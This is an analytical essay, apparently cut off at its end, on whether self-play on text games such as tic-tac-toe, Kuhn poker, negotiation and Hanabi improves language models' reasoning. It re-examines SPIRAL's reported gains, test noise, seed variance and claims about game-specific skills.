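# Which types of game improve general reasoning in language models trained by self-play

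## Self-play on text games and how transfer is measured

In self-play, one model plays all the roles in a game and learns from the results. This method produced some of the strongest programs for backgammon, Go and chess. Since 2025 several groups have applied it to language models, using games simple enough to write out as text, and the models have improved at tasks other than the games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only learned to predict text, by having it play Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against itself. Although the training contained no mathematics problems, the model afterwards scored 8.6 percentage points higher on a set of mathematics tests and 8.4 points higher on tests of general reasoning.

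Transfer is a change in performance on tasks left out of training. SPIRAL used competitive games. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative card game, and *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new competitive ones. Ranking the games by transfer is hard because they differ in several ways at once and some of the tests are very small.

### Four games

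SPIRAL's three games, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, come from TextArena, an open-source collection. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) listed 74 games, 47 of them for two players, though some were unfinished. The developers' package page, *textarena 0.7.4* (Guertler, 2025), gives a total of 100 by July 2025. Each game is a program that describes the position in words, takes a written reply, checks the move against the rules and assigns rewards at the end.

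The designers also tagged each game with the skills they thought it required. They tagged Kuhn poker with strategic planning, bluffing, uncertainty estimation and theory of mind (working out what another player knows or wants). They tagged tic-tac-toe with strategic planning and logical reasoning but not spatial thinking, although Liu and colleagues chose it as their spatial reasoning game. This disagreement between two overlapping groups of researchers is a reason to treat such labels as guesses until someone measures the effect.

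In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking a square on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. Both players see the whole board, so it is a game of perfect information. If both play well, the game ends in a draw.

In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. The third card stays face down. The first player checks (passes) or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins at once. If the second player bets, the first must call or fold.

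The game is small, but it still involves real decisions. A player with a jack who faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, since a jack cannot win. With a queen, the better choice depends on the opponent. If the opponent always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack with probability $q$, then a bet means the opponent holds the jack with probability $q/(1+q)$. Calling therefore earns $(2q-2)/(1+q)$ chips on average, compared with $-1$ for folding. Calling is better only if $q$ is above one third, so a good player has to estimate how often the opponent bluffs.

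In Simple Negotiation, two players each have a stock of goods, which in SPIRAL's version are wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. The players value the goods differently, and neither knows the other's valuations. They exchange offers and counteroffers, each trying to raise the value of its own holdings. According to *MEMO* (2026), success depends on inferring how much the opponent values its goods.

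How the program picks a winner is less clear. Guertler and colleagues describe a game about reaching "mutually beneficial agreements" and give no winning rule. Li and colleagues base GameSmith's negotiation template on SPIRAL's game and score every game built from it as zero-sum (one player's gain is exactly the other's loss). In SPIRAL, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so Liu and colleagues also score the game as zero-sum, even though a trade can help both sides.

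Suppose the winner of a negotiation game is whoever gains more from trading, which is one simple way to pick a single winner. Ann values a unit of wood at 5 and a unit of gold at 10, while Ben values wood at 12 and gold at 8. If Ann gives Ben one wood for one gold, she gains 5 and he gains 4, so Ben loses the game. He would have drawn by refusing to trade. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language models, separates the total pie, which is the sum of both sides' gains, from each side's share of it. In the example the pie is 9, but the reward would depend only on who got the larger share, so a pie of 900 split in the same proportions would earn the same reward. The rules describe a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, but the training signal reflects only the conflict. Results from SPIRAL's negotiation game are therefore weak evidence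 about bargaining in the ordinary sense.

Mini Hanabi, the cooperative game in MARSHAL, is a cut-down version of the card game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a given colour or rank. The team loses one of its few lives when a player plays a wrong card. Yuan and colleagues give both players +1 for every card either plays successfully, up to a maximum of 4. Because hints are scarce, a player has to think about why a partner gave a particular hint. In one reasoning trace from MARSHAL, the model has just been told that it holds a single red card, whose rank is unknown, and it considers whether the hint was a signal to play that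 card.

| Game | Payoff | Information | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | zero-sum | perfect | win, draw or loss |
| Kuhn poker | zero-sum | imperfect: one hidden card each | win, draw or loss in SPIRAL; chips won or lost in MARSHAL |
| Simple Negotiation | mixed-motive by its rules, zero-sum as SPIRAL scores it | imperfect: private valuations | win, draw or loss |
| Mini Hanabi | cooperative | imperfect: own cards hidden | +1 to both players per card played |

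Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi come closest to a clean comparison of competition with cooperation because both hide cards, but they also differ in how often they give rewards. Mini Hanabi rewards the model card by card during play, while poker does so only at the end of a hand. None of the four games combines cooperation with perfect information, so these results can't separate the effect of cooperating from the effect of cooperating with hidden cards.

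### How a model learns from a result

Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to update the model. A language model is called a policy here because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to the text it reads. In SPIRAL, each reply contains a chain of thought, which is the model's written reasoning, followed by a move. The game program acts only on the move. After the game, training makes the winning side's full replies, including the chain of thought, more probable and the losing side's less probable.

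If a habit such as working through cases one by one tends to precede winning moves, training strengthens the habit along with the moves, even though nobody grades the reasoning. In this way, a card game could plausibly change how a model does algebra.

The rule for changing the model's parameters $\theta$ is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

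Here $s_t$ is the model's input text at turn $t$, $y_t$ is its reply, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it assigned to that reply, $R$ is the result of the game and $b$ is the expected result. Moving the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ makes the reply more likely. The advantage, $R-b$, determines how far to move them, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

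All of a player's replies in a game get the same $R$. A blunder in a game that the model won therefore counts as a good move, and these errors in credit average out only over many games. SPIRAL's runs had 400 training steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples in all.

In self-play the same model sits in both seats, and a line in the prompt tells it which player it is. For a zero-sum game the two results always cancel:

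$$R_0 + R_1 = 0$$

One game therefore yields two training examples, one from the winning seat and one from the losing seat. Training has to treat the seats separately because, as Li and colleagues point out, the average result over both seats is always zero, which would leave nothing to maximise. Each seat in turn is the learner, and the other player's moves are part of the environment. Because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, the model's record against itself doesn't measure progress, and researchers have to test it against other opponents or on other tasks. In a cooperative game the two players share one reward, so the self-play score does track skill.

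### Role-conditioned advantage estimation

Using a single expected result $b$ for all games and both players would be misleading, because the two players don't have equal chances. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the first player has an edge. In SPIRAL's self-play training, the first player won 42.7% of games at the start and 62.4% after 400 steps. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the later figure means an expected result of about +0.25 for the first player and about −0.25 for the second. If $b$ were fixed at zero, training would on average reinforce whatever the first player did, partly rewarding it for moving first.

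Liu and colleagues deal with this by role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), which keeps a separate expected result $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and player position $p$. After every game it makes two calculations:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p$$

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The update moves the expected result slightly towards the latest result, and the second line subtracts the updated expected result from the latest one to get the advantage $A_{G,p}$. The decay rate $\alpha$ sets how slowly old results lose weight. SPIRAL uses 0.95, so a result loses half its weight after about fourteen more games in that seat.

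If a first player with an expected result of 0.2 wins, the result is 1, the new expected result is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, and the advantage is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. If the same player loses, the result is −1, the expected result drops to 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.14, and the advantage is −1 − 0.14 = −1.14. Losing from the better seat therefore produces a larger update than winning from it, which is the desired effect.

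Updating the expected result with the latest result before the subtraction is harmless here. A baseline that depends on the moves it helps to judge can bias the gradient, but substituting the first line into the second gives $A = \alpha(R-b)$, where $b$ is the old expected result. The advantage in the example is 0.95 × 0.8, so updating first shrinks every step by 5% without changing its direction.

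RAE makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't teach the model anything about a particular game. When trained without RAE, SPIRAL's model stopped writing out its reasoning.

### The tests

Researchers measure transfer by giving a model the same tests before and after game training and comparing the percentages of correct answers. The conditions are not always identical. In SPIRAL, the prompt includes a few worked examples for the starting model but none for the trained models.

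The table lists the tests that SPIRAL uses and the usual number of questions in each. The last column gives the standard error for one attempt per question, at a score typical of a small model after game training. This is roughly how far the measured score is likely to be from the score the model would get on an unlimited number of similar questions.

| Test | Content | Questions | One question is worth | Standard error (at a score of) |
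|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | competition-style school mathematics | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.9 points (75%) |
| AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | US invitational mathematics exam | 30 each | 3.3 points | 6.5 points (15%) |
| AMC 2023 | easier US mathematics contest | 40 | 2.5 points | 7.9 points (55%) |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad mathematics, text-only part | about 675 | 0.15 points | 1.9 points (40%) |
| Minerva Math | university-level science and mathematics | 272 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points (40%) |
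| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science, four options | 198 | 0.5 points | 3.4 points (35%) |
| MMLU-Pro | many subjects, up to ten options | about 12,000 | under 0.01 points | 0.5 points (55%) |

The multiple-choice tests have a floor. Pure guessing earns 25% on GPQA-Diamond, so the starting model's 30.6% in SPIRAL is not far above chance.

AIME is the extreme case because it has only 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Yuan and colleagues report AIME scores of 33.3, 36.7, 40.0 and 43.3 for various models working alone, which correspond to 10, 11, 12 and 13 solved problems.

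The usual remedy is to let the model try each problem many times and average the results. Liu and colleagues average 32 attempts on AIME and AMC, and the two sets of scores they have published for the model trained on Kuhn poker show how much this can matter. In one set, the model scores 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 10.0% on AIME 2025, equal to four and three solved problems. In the other, which averages 32 attempts, it scores 18.2% and 15.6%. Its scores on MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva, GPQA and MMLU-Pro are identical in both sets, so the AIME scores presumably differ because the researchers measured them differently, not because the model changed.

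Averaging removes the luck of the attempt, though not the luck of which 30 problems are on the exam. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ problems, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. For example, a model averages 15% if it always solves three of the 30 problems, solves three others half the time, and never solves the remaining 24. The standard error of that average is 6.5 points with one attempt per problem and 5.9 with 32. With 32 attempts, the model's score on this particular exam is precise to about half a point, but the model could easily have scored 10% or 20% on a different exam of the same difficulty.

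Comparing two models on the same problems controls for the exam's difficulty, but a model that solves three more problems on one AIME may have learned a method that happens to suit those three.

Small tests also weigh heavily in the averages that papers report. SPIRAL's overall score is the plain mean of eight tests, so the two AIME exams and AMC make up three eighths of it, despite having only 100 of the nearly 14,000 questions. If each question were attempted once, the standard error of that mean would be about 1.7 points, with the three small tests accounting for more than four fifths of the variance. Sampling error could well explain a gap of a point or two between a model trained on poker and one trained on tic-tac-toe, but a gain of eight points over the starting model is far too large for that.

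Results also vary between training runs, because the games a model plays depend on chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the run that combined all three games, using three random seeds. The scores varied by ±2.5 points on AIME 2024 and by ±0.5 on the average of the eight tests. They don't report this variation for the models trained on a single game, though ranking the games requires it.

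## SPIRAL: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and negotiation compared

The most direct way to compare games is to train a separate copy of the same model on each game and give every copy the same tests. Liu and colleagues did this for tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, using copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters. Three copies were trained on one game each, one on tic-tac-toe and poker, and one on all three.

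Every run lasted 400 training steps, used the same learning rate, and allowed replies of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each took about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

Each sample is one move and the reasoning before it, so every run has 51,200 moves, but the number of games differs. A game of tic-tac-toe takes five to nine moves if nobody makes an illegal one, so that run contains roughly 5,700 to 10,200 games. A hand of Kuhn poker takes two or three moves, though SPIRAL's players play several hands in a row, and the length of a negotiation depends on how many offers the players exchange. Each game produces only one result, so some copies of the model learned from more results than others. That difference alone could make one game transfer better than another.

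Liu and colleagues chose which saved copy of the model to test from each run by its rate of illegal moves, the length of its games and its number of wins against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google. They didn't use mathematics scores to choose, so the test results are not inflated by picking the copy that happened to score highest.

### Average scores

Liu and colleagues published the paper in June 2025 and later revised it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. The scores changed between the versions, so the table gives both sets of averages over the eight tests.

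| Games in training | Average, first version | Average, later version | Gain, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1 | 34.0 | |
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.0 | +6.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 41.3 | +7.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 41.4 | 43.4 | +9.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 42.7 | 41.3 | +7.3 |
| All three | 42.3 | 44.5 | +10.5 |

In both versions of the paper, every game raised the average score by more than the gap between the best and worst games. In the later version, negotiation helped least, raising the average by 6.0 points, 3.4 fewer than Kuhn poker, which helped most. Negotiation's gain was nearly two thirds of poker's in that version and more than four fifths in the first.

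Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something the three games have in common. Candidates include the starting model, the evolving opponent and the requirement to write out reasoning and then a legal move in a fixed format. Differences between the games can explain only the rest of the gain, and the averages alone don't establish that they do.

### Scores on each test

The appendix to the first version of SPIRAL breaks the averages down by test. The bottom row shows results for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate recorded games instead of playing its own games.

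| Training | MATH500 | Olympiad-Bench | Minerva | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 50.0 |
| Negotiation | 76.4 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 54.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.6 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 57.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 55.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 76.4 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 37.0 | 56.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
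| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 76.2 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 57.2 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 |
| All three | 74.2 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 57.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| Imitation | 76.0 | 38.4 | 31.2 | 33.0 | 48.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 |

Tic-tac-toe and poker had almost the same effect. On the five larger tests, from MATH500 to MMLU-Pro, the two models' scores differ by 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 points. The 1.2-point difference on MMLU-Pro may not be real, because the first version of the paper contains two scores for the poker model, 56.5 in the appendix and 57.7 in the main results. With the higher score, the two models tie.

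This similarity is evidence against the idea that the content of the game matters much. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden cards, chance or bluffing. If poker improved mathematics by teaching a model to handle uncertainty, tic-tac-toe should have produced a smaller gain, or at least a different pattern across the tests. Tic-tac-toe also has little apparent connection to science or general knowledge, yet it improved scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro as much as poker did.

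SPIRAL reports headline gains from Kuhn poker of 8.6 points in mathematics and 8.4 in general reasoning. The same calculation gives similar gains for tic-tac-toe, about 8 and 8.8 points, and smaller ones for negotiation, 7.4 and about 5.5.

In a web summary of the paper's first version, Liu and colleagues list average mathematics gains of 8.7 points for poker, 5.2 for tic-tac-toe and 4.8 for negotiation, which makes the games look much further apart than they do in the paper. The poker figure is close to the paper's, but the other two are well below the averages of the paper's scores, whether one uses the six mathematics tests or all eight tests. In the paper, poker led tic-tac-toe by about half a point in mathematics and a tenth of a point overall.

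Negotiation did produce different results from the other two games in the first version. The model trained on it scored 3.5 points below the tic-tac-toe model on MMLU-Pro, which has so many questions that an unlucky selection can't explain the gap. It also scored 6.6 points lower on Minerva. But it beat both of the other single-game models by almost three points on OlympiadBench, a test of olympiad mathematics, which suggests that negotiation wasn't simply worse for reasoning.

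In the later version, the three single-game models score within about a point of one another on MATH500, OlympiadBench, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The negotiation model's clearest strength and clearest weakness from the earlier version have both mostly disappeared.

### Poker's lead

Poker's lead over tic-tac-toe grew from 0.1 to 2.1 points. Almost all of that lead comes from the two AIME exams and AMC, the three tests with the fewest questions.

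The averages over 32 attempts on those tests come from the later version. In the first version, Liu and colleagues say they sampled four answers to each question, but every AIME and AMC score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems. Averages over four attempts would usually correspond to fractional numbers, so these scores seem to be based on one answer per problem, though it is unclear how the researchers arrived at that answer.

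Rescoring what appears to be the same poker model raised its two AIME scores by 4.9 and 5.6 points. Those gains add 1.3 points to its average over eight tests, and a higher AMC score accounts for the rest of the two-point rise. The change in scoring method therefore raised the poker model's average by about as much as its entire lead over the tic-tac-toe model.

The poker model's lead may still be real. Scores from 32 attempts are more precise, and its score in the first version may have been low by chance. But the evidence for poker is now narrow. A lead of 2.1 points in the average is about 17 points in total across the tests. If spread evenly over three exams, that is roughly two more problems solved on each, and the larger mathematics tests show no matching advantage.

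The averages for tic-tac-toe (41.3) and negotiation (40.0) are the same to one decimal place in both versions, even though the scoring method changed for three of the eight tests. This could be a coincidence, or some old figures may have been left in the later table by mistake. In that case, poker's new average appears beside averages calculated with the old method.

The later version's appendix contains at least one outdated figure. It gives the range of averages for single-game training as 40.0 to 41.4, carried over from the first version's appendix. That range was correct for the first version, but poker's average in the later version is 43.4.

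### Combining games

Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach complementary skills and that a model gains more by learning them together. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that training on several games "consistently outperforms single-game variants". The averages in that version were 42.7 for tic-tac-toe with poker and 42.3 for all three games, against 41.4 for the best single game.

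Nearly all of that advantage came from the AIME and AMC exams. In the first version, the starting model solved 24 of their 100 problems, the three single-game models solved 29 or 30, and both multi-game models solved 33. If two equally able models disagreed on 15 of the 100 problems, their scores would typically differ by three or four problems by chance alone.

Combining games brought no benefit on the five larger tests. The tic-tac-toe model averaged 50.4, the model trained on tic-tac-toe and poker 50.3, and the poker model 50.1. The model trained on all three games averaged 49.4, and only the negotiation model did worse, at 48.5.

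The later scores change the picture again, as one can see by starting from poker and adding one game at a time:

| Change in training | Effect on average, first version | Effect on average, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Add tic-tac-toe to poker | +1.3 | −2.1 |
| Then add negotiation | −0.4 | +3.2 |

Both effects are reversed in the later figures. Training on poker alone works better than training on poker and tic-tac-toe together, which does no better than tic-tac-toe alone. Adding negotiation to that pair produces the best model, even though negotiation is the weakest of the three games on its own.

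Tic-tac-toe and poker could interfere with each other while negotiation adds something that both lack. But the synergy claim would then apply only to this set of three games, identified after the fact, rather than to combining games in general. Two reversals in a row would also be unsurprising if the differences were mostly noise.

The models trained on several games trained for no longer than the others, so if the program chose the three games equally often, the three-game model had only a third as much practice at poker as the poker model. Even matching the poker model with that little poker practice would suggest that practice at other games can easily replace it. This supports training on several games as a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which game is best. The games don't have to teach different skills for this to hold, because three interchangeable games would give the same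 result.

The ICLR abstract reflects the later figures. The first abstract led with the gains from poker alone, whereas in the new one Liu and colleagues write that training on all three games "yields the strongest results" and put the improvement at up to 10%. The average for all three games supports both statements, as it is 10.5 points above the starting model and 1.1 points above the model trained on poker alone.

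### Repeated runs

Liu and colleagues repeated only the run with all three games, whose average varied by ±0.5 points over three seeds. They ran each single game, and the combination of tic-tac-toe and poker, only once.

One can borrow the ±0.5 and see what follows. If it is a standard deviation and applies to every run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.7$$

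Poker's lead of 2.1 points over tic-tac-toe would then be three standard deviations, which is unlikely to be luck. Tic-tac-toe's lead of 1.3 points over negotiation would be a little under two, which is weaker evidence of a difference. The drop of 2.1 points from adding tic-tac-toe to poker would be as unlikely to be luck as poker's lead, so accepting that lead because seeds vary little also means accepting that this combination did harm.

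Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how much runs vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.5 from three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 3 for the true value. If the true value were 1.5, poker's lead would be one standard deviation. Models trained on one game may also vary more than models trained on three, since training on a mixture is less likely to fit the quirks of one game.

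Repeating the training runs with new seeds also leaves the exam problems unchanged. If AIME 2024 happened to suit what the poker model learned, it would probably suit a second poker model too, and the lead would look stable without extending to other exams. A good test of the ranking would need both repeated runs and more contest problems.

The extra runs would not take very much compute. Each takes about 200 H100 hours, so two more runs for each of the three single games would take about 1,200. Adding older AIME exams to the tests would take far less, since it needs no new training.

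Little of the ranking is well supported so far. Negotiation has the lowest average in both versions. Poker has the highest average of the single games in both, but its lead over tic-tac-toe was too small to mean anything in the first version and depends on three small exams in the later one, which is only a weak reason to prefer it. The two combinations of games switched order between versions.

### Imitating expert games

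A model can learn a game through distillation, by imitating the written output of a stronger model, instead of learning from its own results. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the starting model, play against itself, and they collected 25,000 winning games. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce the winner's reasoning and moves.

In the first version of SPIRAL, imitation raised the average from 33.1 to 38.4, while self-play on poker raised it to 41.4. The main results understate self-play's advantage because they list the imitation model's average as 39.7. Its eight scores are the same there as in the appendix, and they average 38.4.

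Imitation thus added about 5 points, compared with roughly 8 for self-play, and the two methods helped on different tests. The imitation model nearly matched the poker self-play model on MATH500 (76.0 against 76.4), tied with it on OlympiadBench (38.4), and solved one more problem on each AIME exam. The self-play model was ahead by 11.2 points on Minerva, about 8 on MMLU-Pro, 7.5 on AMC and 4 on GPQA.

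So self-play's advantage was largest on university-level science problems and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, rather than on contest mathematics. In those areas the imitation model had barely improved on the starting model (48.8 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro). Imitation may have trained the model to write like another model, while reinforcement learning only made some of its existing patterns more frequent and so disturbed less of what it had already learned. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

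The amounts of imitation and self-play data are hard to compare, because Liu and colleagues count the first in games and the second in moves. If the winner made at least two or three moves in a typical game, 25,000 games contained at least as many examples as the 51,200 moves of a self-play run. For the later version, they also trained a model to imitate 52,000 games, about one game for every move in the self-play run, so a shortage of data is even less likely to have handicapped imitation.

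Some of the gain from imitating Qwen3-32B's games may have come from its way of reasoning rather than from the games themselves. Qwen3-32B is much better at mathematics than the model that imitated it, and its orderly reasoning would be present in anything it wrote. In self-play, the model learns only from its own text, so the gain is better evidence that playing games can improve a model's reasoning, though it leaves open which game the model should play.

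## Whether each game teaches its own skill

If each game trains a different skill, the best game depends on what the model should get better at, and a mixture should beat any single game. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues proposed a skill that each game would teach. They expected tic-tac-toe to help with geometry and spatial visualisation, because players look for lines and block threats on a grid. They expected Kuhn poker to help with probability and expected value, and negotiation to help with optimisation, or finding the best result within several limits, such as a fixed stock of goods.

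Liu and colleagues call these expectations hypotheses when describing the games, but present them as results in the introduction to the first version of the paper. There they write that tic-tac-toe "trains spatial reasoning" and poker "builds probabilistic thinking". The ICLR abstract keeps the general claim that different games develop "complementary strengths".

The eight tests are a poor check on this because each of them mixes topics. The tic-tac-toe and poker models had nearly the same scores on the larger tests, but one could still be better at geometry and the other at probability. A direct check would compare the two models on both kinds of problem:

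$$\Delta = (P_{\text{prob}} - T_{\text{prob}}) - (P_{\text{geom}} - T_{\text{geom}})$$

Here $P$ and $T$ are the scores of the models trained on poker and tic-tac-toe. If the mapping is right, $\Delta$ should be clearly positive. MATH500 has only about 40 problems in each of these subjects, which gives $\Delta$ a standard error of roughly 14 points with one attempt per problem. The full MATH test set, from which MATH500 is drawn, has nearly 480 in each, which would reduce the error to about 4 points. Liu and colleagues instead tested the mapping on unfamiliar games and looked for signs of transfer in the models' written reasoning.

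### The calculation in a poker hand

Poker has the most obvious link to mathematics. For example, if an opponent bluffs with a jack one third as often as they bet with a king, one bet in four is a bluff, and a player with a queen who faces a bet loses one chip on average whether they call or fold.

The bluffer has a similar problem. A first player with a jack who checks and then folds to any bet always loses one chip. If it bets, it wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when the opponent calls. The opponent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king, and a king always calls. If a queen calls with probability $c$, the bluff earns

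$$EV(\text{bluff}) = \tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\big[(1-c) - 2c\big] = -1 + \tfrac12(1-3c)$$

This equals −1 when $c$ is one third. If the queen calls less often than that, bluffing pays.

A model that reasons this way lists the possible cases, uses the opponent's bet to revise their probabilities, weights each outcome by its probability and compares the totals. To find the balance point, it also has to set two expressions equal and solve for the unknown. These steps are all useful in contest problems about counting and probability, and listing cases is useful in most of mathematics.

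The model doesn't have to reason like this, though. With three cards, a good strategy fits into a few rules, such as folding a jack to any bet and always calling with a king. Training rewards the winner whether it calculated or followed a rule.

SPIRAL's reward also differs from the number of chips won. The players play several hands, and each then gets a single result of win, draw or loss. Suppose the winner is whoever has more chips at the end, and a player holding the queen faces a bet in the last hand. If the players were level before the hand, folding loses the match, while calling wins it one time in four. If the player with the queen was two chips ahead, folding secures a draw, while calling wins a quarter of the time and loses the rest. The right choice therefore depends on the score, even though folding and calling lose the same number of chips on average. The expected-value calculations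 in the model's reasoning only approximate what training rewards.

### Unseen games

Liu and colleagues paired each training game with one the models had never played. They paired tic-tac-toe with Snake, in which two players steer snakes around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding collisions. They paired poker with Pig Dice, in which a player rolls a die as often as they like and then banks the points, but loses the turn's points if they roll a 1. They paired negotiation with Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other.

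The three specialist models, each trained on a single game, then played one another. The table gives each model's win rate against the other two.

| Trained on | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | **56.0%** | 56.7% | 48.7% |
| Kuhn poker | 42.5% | **91.7%** | 45.4% |
| Negotiation | 41.0% | 1.1% | **55.8%** |

The predicted specialist came first in all three games. If the specialists were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 27, so it is the best evidence for the mapping. That evidence depends on Liu and colleagues having chosen the pairs in advance. In the first version of the paper, they mention seven unseen games, name five and use three of them in this comparison.

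The paper doesn't report how many games these percentages are based on. The three figures for Snake and the three for tic-tac-toe in the same comparison are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 games per specialist, or 100 against each opponent. The gap between two specialists would then have a standard error of about 6 points. The tic-tac-toe model's 13.5-point lead over the poker model in Snake is a little over twice that. The negotiation model's 7.1-point lead in Truth and Deception would be only slightly more than one standard error if the number of games was similar.

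The differences in Pig Dice are far too large to be luck. The game also calls for the same kind of calculation as poker. If a player has $t$ points at stake, another roll adds 4 points on average with probability 5/6 and loses the $t$ points with probability 1/6, so rolling changes the expected total by

$$\tfrac56 \times 4 - \tfrac16\, t = \frac{20-t}{6}$$

A player who wants the most points per turn should therefore keep rolling until the turn is worth 20.

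But the negotiation model's 1.1% win rate is too low for a model that judges these risks only slightly worse, because a slightly weaker player would still win many games by luck. It suggests that the model makes a gross error in nearly every game. A player who banks after every roll averages 3.3 points a turn, compared with about 8 for one who banks at 20, and would almost always lose a race to 100. A player who never banks, or who makes illegal moves, would do just as badly. Guertler and colleagues warn that TextArena results reflect a model's understanding of the rules and required format as well as its skill at the game.

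The negotiation model's collapse also inflated the other two models' win rates. With its games excluded, the poker model still beat the tic-tac-toe model about 84% of the time. This could come from better risk assessment or from a habit that happened to suit Pig Dice.

A fixed opponent gives a cleaner comparison, because one specialist's collapse can't raise another's score. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues had each model play Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite in three unseen games: Snake, Liar's Dice (in which players bid on the total of everyone's hidden dice), and Connect Four (which is close to tic-tac-toe but requires a line of four on a larger grid).

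| Trained on | Liar's Dice (probability) | Connect Four (spatial) | Snake (spatial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 31.4% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Kuhn poker | 24.9% | 39.1% | 33.9% |
| Negotiation | 12.3% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| All three | 51.4% | 39.3% | 37.2% |

Here the expected link between a game and its skill did not hold for any game. Among the specialists, the tic-tac-toe model was best at the dice game and worst at both spatial games, including Snake, where it had beaten the other specialists.

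Liu and colleagues say they played 512 games in tests of this kind, which would make the standard error about 2 points for each win rate and 3 points for the difference between two win rates. The count is uncertain, since 24.9% and 33.9% don't correspond to a whole number of wins out of 512. If 512 is right, the poker model's lead over the tic-tac-toe model in Connect Four is nearly three standard errors, and the tic-tac-toe model's lead in Liar's Dice is a little over two. The differences in Snake could easily be due to chance.

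For the later version, Liu and colleagues tested the specialists against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a stronger model, on Snake, Pig Dice and Truth and Deception. The three specialists performed nearly equally in every game. With 512 games per result, the test could miss a difference of a few points, but it would very likely detect a model that fails at Pig Dice altogether. The lopsided Pig Dice scores therefore seem to reflect how these particular models played against each other more than how well each one handles probability.

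In the first version, the model trained on all three games did better than any specialist on each unseen game. It averaged 42.6% on these games, compared with 32.6% for the poker model, the best specialist. Most of this lead came from Liar's Dice, since the three-game model was ahead of the poker model by only 3.3 points in Snake and 0.2 points in Connect Four. Liu and colleagues' web summary gives the three-game model's average on unseen games as 44.9%, but that figure includes the three games it had practised. Combining separate skills could explain the three-game model's lead, but so could practice with several sets of rules, which may make a model better at reading new ones.

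### Reasoning patterns in poker and mathematics

To find out how poker might help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues compared the model's reasoning in the two settings. They collected 290 games of Kuhn poker, mostly from winning players, and 46,792 attempted solutions to problems from MATH500, AIME, OlympiadBench and Minerva. Both sets came from the start of training, step 128 and step 400. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify recurring patterns in samples of up to 40 pieces of reasoning, and then to label the full collection.

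The researchers settled on three patterns. Case analysis means going through the possibilities one by one, expected-value calculation means weighting outcomes by their probabilities, and pattern recognition means noticing regularities. The table shows how often each appeared at the end of training.

| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |
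| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

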